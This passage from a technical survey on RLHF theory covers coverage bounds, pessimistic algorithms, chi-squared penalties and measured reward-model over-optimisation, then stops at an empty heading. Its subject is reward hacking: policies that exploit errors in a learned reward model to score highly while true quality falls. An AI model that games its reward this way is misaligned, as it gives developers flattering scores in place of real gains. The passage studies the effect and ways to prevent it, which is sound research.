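3. The chi-squared divergence is $\chi^2(D_\pi\|D)=\mathbb{E}_D[(w-1)^2]$. Since $w$ averages 1 over $D$, this equals $\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]-1$.

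Together they give

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[r^*]\big|\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\|D)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}.$$

The first factor is the coverage measure from the first section. The bound also holds for regularised values, because the KL penalty is the same under both rewards and so cancels.

Suppose there is one prompt, and the reference policy supplied all the training responses. It gives one particular response with probability 0.0025. The reward model overrates this response by 1 and is exactly right about all the others, so its RMS error is $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$. Now take a policy that gives the overrated response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The ratio $w$ is 200 for the overrated response and about 0.5 for the rest, so

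$$1+\chi^2=0.0025\times200^2+0.9975\times0.501^2\approx100.25.$$

The square root is about 10.01, and the bound is 0.501. The actual error is 0.5.

This policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 2.3 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If all the responses are in fact equally good, RLHF with $\beta\approx0.17$ produces exactly this policy. A developer who checked the reward model on 100 fresh responses from the reference policy would have a 78% chance of missing the flaw.

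The bound is nearly exact here because Cauchy-Schwarz is tight when the error is proportional to $w$. Optimisation pushes the two towards proportionality because it raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates.

The RMS error is hard to measure. Comparisons don't determine the constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt, and Tang and colleagues note that this error typically can't be read directly from preference labels. For a single prompt, the constant cancels in the policy's gain over the reference policy. The same argument shows that the gain computed from the learned reward is off by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the standard deviation of $e$. In the example, it is off by exactly this bound, 0.4975.

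If the prompts change as well, the coverage measure is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for responses. With a factor of 2 for prompts and 10 for responses, the reward model's error could be amplified twentyfold.

### How greedy optimisation fails

The bound concerns the value of one fixed policy, but developers care about the gap to a better one. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest value under $\hat r$, let $\pi_c$ be a policy that we would like to match, and write $\hat V$ for value under the learned reward. Then

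$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi_c)-\hat V(\pi_c)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi_c)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat V$. The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates $\pi_c$, which is small if the data cover $\pi_c$. The last bracket is how much it overrates $\hat\pi$. Nobody knows in advance which policy $\hat\pi$ will be, so the data must cover every policy that training might produce to guarantee that this bracket is small.

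Zhu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood has this problem, using an example with one prompt and four responses, A, B, C and D. Rewards are linear in three features with weights $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, though the third feature is always zero. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between A and B, and the remaining one is between B and C. No comparison includes D.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if B beats C | Pessimistic score |
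|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −0.9 or less |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1 or less |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | slightly below 0.1 |

(The learned rewards and pessimistic scores are for large $n$.)

B is worse than C, but it still wins their only comparison 27% of the time. Maximum likelihood then makes the first weight as large as the limits on $\theta$ allow, about 1.36 instead of −1. The greedy policy chooses A, which is a full point worse than D. More comparisons between A and B do nothing to correct this, so the expected gap stays near 0.27 however large $n$ becomes. (The proof settles for a lower bound of 0.1.)

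This doesn't contradict the previous section's lemma, which covers only the compared pairs. With 10,000 comparisons, the mistake about B and C adds only about 0.024 to the RMS error.

### Pessimism

The pessimistic version starts with the same maximum-likelihood fit. It then considers every $\theta$ within a distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$, measured in the norm $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$, where $f$ is the error bound from the lemma. It scores each policy by its worst reward over this set, relative to a reference feature vector $v$. Ignoring the limit on the length of $\theta$, the score is

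$$\hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\|\phi_\pi-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector. The second term is a penalty for being poorly covered. With 10,000 comparisons and C as the reference, the norm in the penalty is about 100 for A and B but about 1 for D. Although nobody compared D with anything, it differs from C in the same feature in which A differs from B, and there are thousands of comparisons between A and B.

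The proof uses the three brackets again, with the pessimistic score in place of $\hat V$. The set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$, in which case no policy's worst-case score exceeds its true value, and the last bracket can't be positive. Only the first bracket remains, which gives

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\le 2f\,\|\phi_{\pi_c}-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

In the example, the learner picks D once there are enough comparisons. Before that, it may pick C, which loses only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no other method can improve on this bound's rate by more than a constant factor.

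The result is limited because it needs known features. Neural networks have no simple formula for the penalty, so Zhu and colleagues suggest heuristic substitutes, including InstructGPT's regularisation towards its original policy.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to general classes of reward functions. Their FREEHAND algorithm keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses. Because the advantage is a difference in rewards, the unknown constant in each prompt's reward cancels.

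Coverage then becomes a question about the reward class. For a candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r(x,y,y')$ be the error in its predicted reward difference between $y$ and $y'$. Let $\bar\Delta_r$ be the average of this error, counting underrating of $y$ as positive, when $y$ comes from the target policy $\pi_c$ and $y'$ from the reference distribution. In the version of the definition that *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives for prompts and responses, the coverage coefficient $C(\pi_c)$ is the smallest non-negative number such that, for every candidate reward $r$,

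$$\bar\Delta_r\le C(\pi_c)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r^2\big]}.$$

The coefficient is the largest factor by which an error on the data can grow when it affects the target policy. If the class contains the true reward and all rewards are bounded, then with high probability

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{c\,C(\pi_c)}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class in much the same way as a covering number, $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid.

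This is single-policy coverage, since the coefficient involves only $\pi_c$. If $\pi_c$ is the reference distribution, the coefficient is zero. So if a developer uses the data distribution as the reference, the resulting policy is at least as good as the one behind the data. Greedy optimisation can't guarantee this.

If the target policy is at most 200 times as likely as the data to give any response, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{200}\approx14$. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the coefficient, so the previous section's figure of 37 million for a reward range of 2 could become 7.4 billion. A greedy learner would need such a bound for every policy it might end up with. If one of those policies always gives a response that has probability 0.0025 in the data, the worst-case coefficient for an unrestricted reward class is 20. For the first section's policy, which always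 gives one particular 100-token response, it is $2^{50}$.

Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single tokens is not enough when people judge whole responses. A target policy may be at most 1.1 times as likely as the data to produce each token, but $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$ times as likely to produce a whole 100-token response. In their worst-case examples, token-level coverage leaves every learner with a gap that no amount of data removes, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps. Their second lower bound on the gap grows as coverage of whole responses gets worse, at nearly the rate in FREEHAND's guarantee.

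The data must also cover the target to some extent. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) shows this for ordinary rewards with a simple example. There are three actions, and the data show only the first, which always earns 0. In one possible world the second action earns 1 and the third earns 0, and in another these rewards are swapped. The data are identical in both worlds, so any policy loses at least half a point in one of them.

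FREEHAND is hard to compute exactly because it searches for the best policy against the worst reward function. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses adversarial training to make the policy conservative. The paper also describes a method that trains against the plain maximum-likelihood reward. This method still has a guarantee, but the bound includes an extra coverage coefficient for KL-regularised policies.

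Developers rarely use these pessimistic algorithms exactly as the theory describes them. More often they check that the reward model has a low error on held-out comparisons. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret (the paper's term for the suboptimality gap). But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret, and similar problems remain with regularisation.

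The two results are compatible because "low enough" depends on the data distribution. If every response has probability at least $q$ in the data, a reward model with RMS error $\epsilon$ can misjudge a response by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt q$, so greedy optimisation loses at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt q$ in reward. For 100-token responses with $q=2^{-100}$, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an RMS error of about $4\times10^{-17}$. With an RMS error just above 0.05, the reward model can overrate a response of probability 0.0025 by slightly more than 1. If that response is really 1 point worse than all the others, the greedy policy gives it every time.

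### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true reward with people would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

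They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

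where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. (Gao and colleagues call them alpha and beta, but this beta is not the strength of the KL penalty.) In both cases the gold reward first rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. For best-of-$N$ the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and has vanished at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning it vanishes at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

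Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula after seeing data up to $N=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at zero, where it probably fails.

Larger proxy reward models and more data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same data did not change the gold reward, whereas using four times as much data helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

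The fall in gold reward supports the coverage explanation. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the gold reward would still rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length not covered by it.

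The chi-squared bound greatly overstates how fast the damage from over-optimisation grows. Best-of-$N$ can't make any response more than $N$ times as likely, so its coverage measure is at most $\sqrt N$, which is 32 at $N=1{,}000$ and 245 at $N=60{,}000$. This limit grows exponentially with KL, but Gao and colleagues subtract a term for over-optimisation, $b\,d^2$, that grows only in proportion to KL. So optimisation does exploit mistakes in real reward models, but these mistakes are much less concentrated on rare responses than the worst case allows.

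Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern for DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic fit in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so these data provide little evidence about the exact form.

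Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable for a given prompt. With $n$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more over the initial policy than

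$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ holds because moving probability towards good responses increases the KL divergence. The limit from $n$ holds because $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses, and the learner has no information about the rest. At best, it can pick the highest of about $2pn$ normal draws, whose value grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. There is also a method that achieves this rate up to a constant.

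If $p=0.01$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. Each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats to the distance the policy can usefully drift.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $n$ pairs of responses, with $n$ up to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$N$ reached for any $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log n}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for $\sqrt n$ and 57% for $n$. However, $\log n$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log n}$. The returns to more comparisons are clearly close to logarithmic, but the square root is less certain.

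These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so they may miss problems that appear during reinforcement learning. They also used no human labels. The theory treats the reward of each response as independent of the others, which rules out the kind of generalisation that let the pessimistic learner choose D without any comparison involving D.

In the construction of Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward levels off as $K$ grows and never falls, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a fall. The proxy in the construction is the average reward of each response given the comparisons, so it returns to the overall mean for responses about which the comparisons give no information. Averaged over the possible true rewards, such a proxy doesn't overrate any policy, even one chosen to maximise it. The measured fall therefore depends on proxies that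 give high scores to responses with little evidence to support them.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

A developer can also sample responses from the current policy and ask people to compare them, instead of being pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. Tang and colleagues note that this reduces the coverage factor in their bound, though they don't derive how many labels it takes. If a share $\lambda$ of the reward model's data comes from the current policy, no response can be more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely under that policy as in the data, so the coverage measure is at most $1/\sqrt\lambda$, however far the policy has drifted. For example, if 10% of the data comes from the current policy, the measure is at most 3.2.

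In the example with one overrated response, 10% fresh data raises that response's share of the data from 0.25% to about 5.2% and lowers the coverage measure from 10 to 2.25. If the reward model still overrated the response by 1, its RMS error would rise from 0.05 to 0.23. The bound on the value error would still be about 0.5, but the mistake would be much easier to detect, and fitting the new comparisons would tend to correct it.

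The improved coverage applies only to the policy that supplied the fresh responses. Training against the corrected reward model produces another policy, which may exploit a different error in the reward model, so the developer has to repeat the process. Pooling equal amounts of data from $k$ rounds keeps the coverage measure for the latest sampled policy at or below $\sqrt k$, which is only 2 after four rounds. Using only the fourth round's data would reduce the measure to 1 but leave a quarter as much data.

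Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict the benefit, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds then adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round helps less at a given distance. But the formula also predicts that the gold reward peaks at $k$ times the single-round distance, and that the peak is $k$ times as high. Gao and colleagues warn that the prediction must fail beyond some number of rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports an analysis by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining reward models on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, but the performance gains shrank from one round to the next.

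## How far does the KL penalty limit the damage from drift?

In practice, developers rely on the KL penalty more than on pessimism. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the usual guard against a policy that exploits the reward model's errors. How much protection it gives depends on what a small KL divergence implies about the average error.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

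Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ again be the reward model's error. For any policy $\pi$ and any $\lambda>0$, a standard result, the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(\lambda e)\big]\Big).$$

If every error lies in an interval of width $W$, the logarithm is at most $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]+\lambda^2W^2/8$. The best choice of $\lambda$ then yields

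$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\le W\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$ obey a similar bound, with $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the right.

This guarantee is weak at the distances that RLHF usually covers. With $W=1$, keeping the change in average error below 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. Even picking the better-scoring of two samples gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, for which the bound is 0.31. The policy from the previous section that gives an overrated response half the time has a divergence of 2.3 nats, for which the bound is 1.07. This last bound is useless because errors in an interval of width 1 can't change the average by more than 1.

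The bound also depends on the largest possible error, not on the reward model's accuracy on its training data. A guarantee that improves with the reward model's average accuracy needs the chi-squared divergence, as in the change-of-measure bound. A small chi-squared divergence implies a small KL divergence, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, suppose a policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular 100-token response, each of whose tokens has probability one half under the reference policy. Its KL divergence is 0.64 nats, the same as for best-of-4 sampling, but its coverage measure is about 11 trillion, compared with at most 2 for best-of-4.

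If the reward model's errors can't exceed 1, that policy is nearly harmless, because it misbehaves only 1% of the time. The danger is greater if the reward model can overrate a response by thousands of points.

### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any learned-reward target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy meets both.

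To construct one, take all the responses that score above a threshold $t$, raise their combined probability to $c/t$, and scale down the rest. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the KL penalty falls to zero as the threshold $t$ rises, because the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. The penalty doesn't vanish with an exponential tail, where the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$.

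For example, suppose a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Responses that score above 1,000 then average 1,500, and a policy that gives them 1% of the time adds 15 to the average learned reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives responses scoring above one million 0.001% of the time adds the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can barely change over such a small KL divergence. The policy therefore scores much higher on the learned reward but is essentially no better than the reference policy.

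The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the penalty works much better. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, which splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. Independence means that the second factor doesn't interfere with the first, so the average true reward rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. (For this to hold at every $\beta$, the tails must fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.)

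Independence is hard to replace with a weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, and true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Nearly all responses with extremely high scores then come from this middle group and have large positive errors, so selecting for the learned reward brings no gain in true quality in the limit.

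Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Pythia's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. An outlier left it unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found none that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

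This is moderately good evidence that ordinary reward models don't have the catastrophic problem. But a sample of 16,000 texts contains little information about anything rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward, not its error. Light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, which would violate the independence assumption. They think the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

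### Bounded errors and the choice of $\beta$

A developer can rule out infinite rewards by limiting the reward model's output to a range of width $R$. The KL-regularised optimum can still raise the probability of a response by a very large factor:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\le e^{R/\beta},$$

because $Z(x)$ is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is about $5\times10^8$.

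In the earlier example, a single overrated response has probability 0.0025 under the reference policy and a learned reward of 1. Every other response has a learned reward of 0, although all the responses are equally good.

| $\beta$ | Share of the overrated response | KL from reference (nats) | Coverage measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 27% | 1.0 | 5.5 |
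| 0.167 | 50% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 5.8 | 20 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 6.0 | 20 |

If the response were actually a point worse than the others, with the same learned reward, the policy would lose 0.98 points at $\beta=0.1$.

The policy switches abruptly to a response with probability $q$ and a learned advantage of $a$ when $\beta$ falls below about $a/\log(1/q)$, which is 0.167 here. For a single 100-token response with probability $2^{-100}$, the threshold is 0.014, so even $\beta=0.05$ protects well against an error on one such response. An error shared by a whole family of responses, such as unusually long answers, is more dangerous because their combined probability may well be 0.0025.

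Raising $\beta$ also limits real improvements. At $\beta=1$, a rare response that really is a point better than the rest stays at 0.7% too. The penalty depends only on how probable a response is under the reference policy, not on how much evidence supports its score.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that in some problems no value of $\beta$ handles this trade-off well. Their example has two equally common prompts and four possible responses. On one prompt, response A has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Responses B and C each have a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and one has a true reward of 1 while the other has 0. Response D is common and has a true reward of 0. The learner considers just two reward functions, which differ only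 in whether B or C has the reward of 1.

About 37% of datasets contain neither B nor C on this prompt. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. No algorithm could tell from such data whether B or C is better, but a sensible one should at least do as well as always giving A, which the data cover well. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the KL-regularised policy instead gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time.

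Avoiding this requires $\beta$ above roughly $1/(2\log n)$, and the other prompt makes a large $\beta$ costly. There A is only slightly better than the alternatives, and a strong penalty stops the policy from choosing it consistently. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the loss relative to always giving A is at least of order $1/\log n$ with constant probability. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves $1/\log n$, but reduces the usual $1/\sqrt n$ by a factor of 32. (The example changes with $n$, so this is a worst-case result and not a learning curve for one task.)

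The remedy is a penalty that grows as fast as the possible error. Let $C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which equals $1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and is the square of the coverage measure. Let $\epsilon$ be the RMS error in the predicted reward difference between two responses from the reference policy. By the change-of-measure argument, the reward model misjudges a policy's advantage over the reference policy by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. Now choose the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the learned value minus $\beta C_\pi$. For any target policy $\pi_c$,

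$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi_c}}+\beta C_{\pi_c}+\Big(\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}-\beta C_{\hat\pi}\Big).$$

The bracket never exceeds $\epsilon^2/4\beta$, however far $\hat\pi$ has drifted, because the penalty is quadratic in $\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}$ and the error is linear in it. With a KL penalty, the bracket would be $\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which can be very large. For example, the policy that gives one 100-token response 1% of the time has a $\sqrt{C}$ of 11 trillion but a KL of 0.64 nats. With the best $\beta$, the whole bound is $2\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi_c}}$, which is 0.14 for $\epsilon=0.05$ and $C_{\pi_c}=2$.

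Huang and colleagues turn this into a variant of DPO, which they call $\chi$PO. DPO works because the optimal policy reveals the reward up to a constant. A pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward is then no longer recoverable from the policy. They therefore penalise both divergences. If $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reward becomes $\beta(w+\log w)$ plus a constant for each prompt, and the loss is

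$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(w_{w,i}+\log w_{w,i}\big)-\beta\big(w_{l,i}+\log w_{l,i}\big)\Big),$$

where $w_{w,i}$ and $w_{l,i}$ are the ratios for the winning and losing responses. (The algorithm also clips the difference inside the sigmoid.) The only other change from DPO is the extra $w$.

Under this combined penalty, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $1+R/\beta$. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$ that factor is 21, compared with $5\times10^8$ for KL alone. At $\beta=0.1$, the overrated response has a probability of 2.2%, compared with 98% for KL alone.

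Part of this difference arises because the combined penalty is stronger at the same $\beta$. A fairer comparison adjusts $\beta$ so that both methods do equally well on a response that the data cover. In the email example, the model gives the polite reply 98% of the time with either KL at $\beta=0.2$ or the combined penalty at $\beta=0.12$. At these settings, it gives the rare overrated response 27% of the time with KL and 1.8% of the time with the combined penalty.

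The guarantee for $\chi$PO, with a suitable $\beta$, is

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\le c\,S\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_c}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $c$ is a constant and $S$, which can be as low as $2R$, limits the reward differences that those policies imply. It assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a policy class that contains the optimum under the combined penalty. With $R=1$, $C_{\pi_c}=2$, a million candidates, 40,000 comparisons, $\delta=0.05$ and $c=1$, the bound is 0.43.

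This guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, and it requires neither known features nor an intractable search. However, coverage again means ratios of probabilities, which can be extremely large for long responses. The best $\beta$ depends on the target's coverage, which developers don't know, and a default choice replaces $\sqrt{C_{\pi_c}}$ in the bound with $C_{\pi_c}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough if preferences don't follow from any reward function.

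They tested $\chi$PO on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge win rates against a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, DPO performs within the margin of error of $\chi$PO. But a badly chosen $\beta$ or too much training harms $\chi$PO far less than DPO, which matters most to developers who can't measure true quality well enough to tune $\beta$ or the amount of training.

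### Keeping KL and adding an SFT loss

Others keep the KL penalty and add pessimism separately. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a game in which the policy plays against an adversarial reward model. The reward function is chosen to fit the comparisons but give the policy a low score relative to some baseline responses, such as the preferred ones in the data. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts in this choice.

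If the order of the two players doesn't matter, the policy can respond to each reward function $r$ with its KL-regularised optimum. The adversary then minimises the comparison loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y_{\text{base}})$. By the formula behind DPO, this last expression is $-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the baseline response. The reference policy doesn't change during training, so the objective reduces to

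$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\lambda\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_{\text{base}}\mid x)\big],$$

which is the DPO loss plus an SFT loss on the baseline responses.

A small example shows why the extra SFT loss helps. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and the only comparison shows that A beats B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when B has probability zero, whatever probability A has. The policy may therefore give half its probability to C, even though the data contain no information about C. The SFT loss pushes that probability back to A.

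With $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and a suitable $\lambda$, the method satisfies

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{c\,(1+e^R)^2\big(C(\pi_c)^2+1\big)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n},$$

where $C(\pi_c)$ is the single-policy coefficient from FREEHAND and $\mathcal N$ again measures the size of the reward class. The coefficient enters as a square, so doubling it can multiply the number of comparisons needed by 16, compared with 4 for FREEHAND. The KL term matters too. For a target 69 nats from the reference policy, it adds 0.35 to the bound at $n=40{,}000$.

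The order of the players doesn't matter if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Classes of linear rewards are convex, but classes of neural networks generally aren't. Huang and colleagues show that the SFT loss also fails in their four-response example, because it is the same for both candidate policies and so can't favour either. A convex class would also contain the average of the two reward functions, which scores A, B and C equally, and the matching policy at $\beta=0.05$ would give A almost every time. The counterexample removes the guarantee for non-convex classes, but it doesn't show that the SFT loss is useless in practice, because training a real language model chooses among far more than two policies.

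Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without the extra loss. The extra loss kept the probability of the preferred responses in the data clearly higher during training. GPT-4 preferred the models trained with it to the DPO ones in 56% and 54% of 150 test cases. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is decisive alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

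### Making the penalty depend on the evidence

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a more direct combination called KL-PCB. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward and then applies the usual closed-form policy. In their setting there are $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, and the data contain noisy rewards instead of comparisons. For a response that appears $N$ times in the data, the penalty is

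$$\sqrt{\frac{4\log(2SA/\delta)}{N}}.$$

We can return to the overrated response, treating all the others as a single alternative and setting $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. If the response appeared 10 times among 4,000, its penalty is 1.32 and its share of the policy falls to about 0.02%. If it appeared 1,000 times among 400,000 and still averaged a reward of 1, its penalty is 0.13 and its share is 94%. An ordinary KL penalty would give it 98% in both cases.

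Ji and colleagues prove that KL-PCB needs only single-policy coverage, and that no algorithm can improve on its regularised gap by more than logarithmic factors. For greedy learning, which doesn't use pessimism, the best bound they list carries a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is an upper bound, so greedy learning may do better. The main obstacle to using KL-PCB with language models is that hardly any response appears twice, so developers would have to estimate uncertainty by some method other than counting.

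### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

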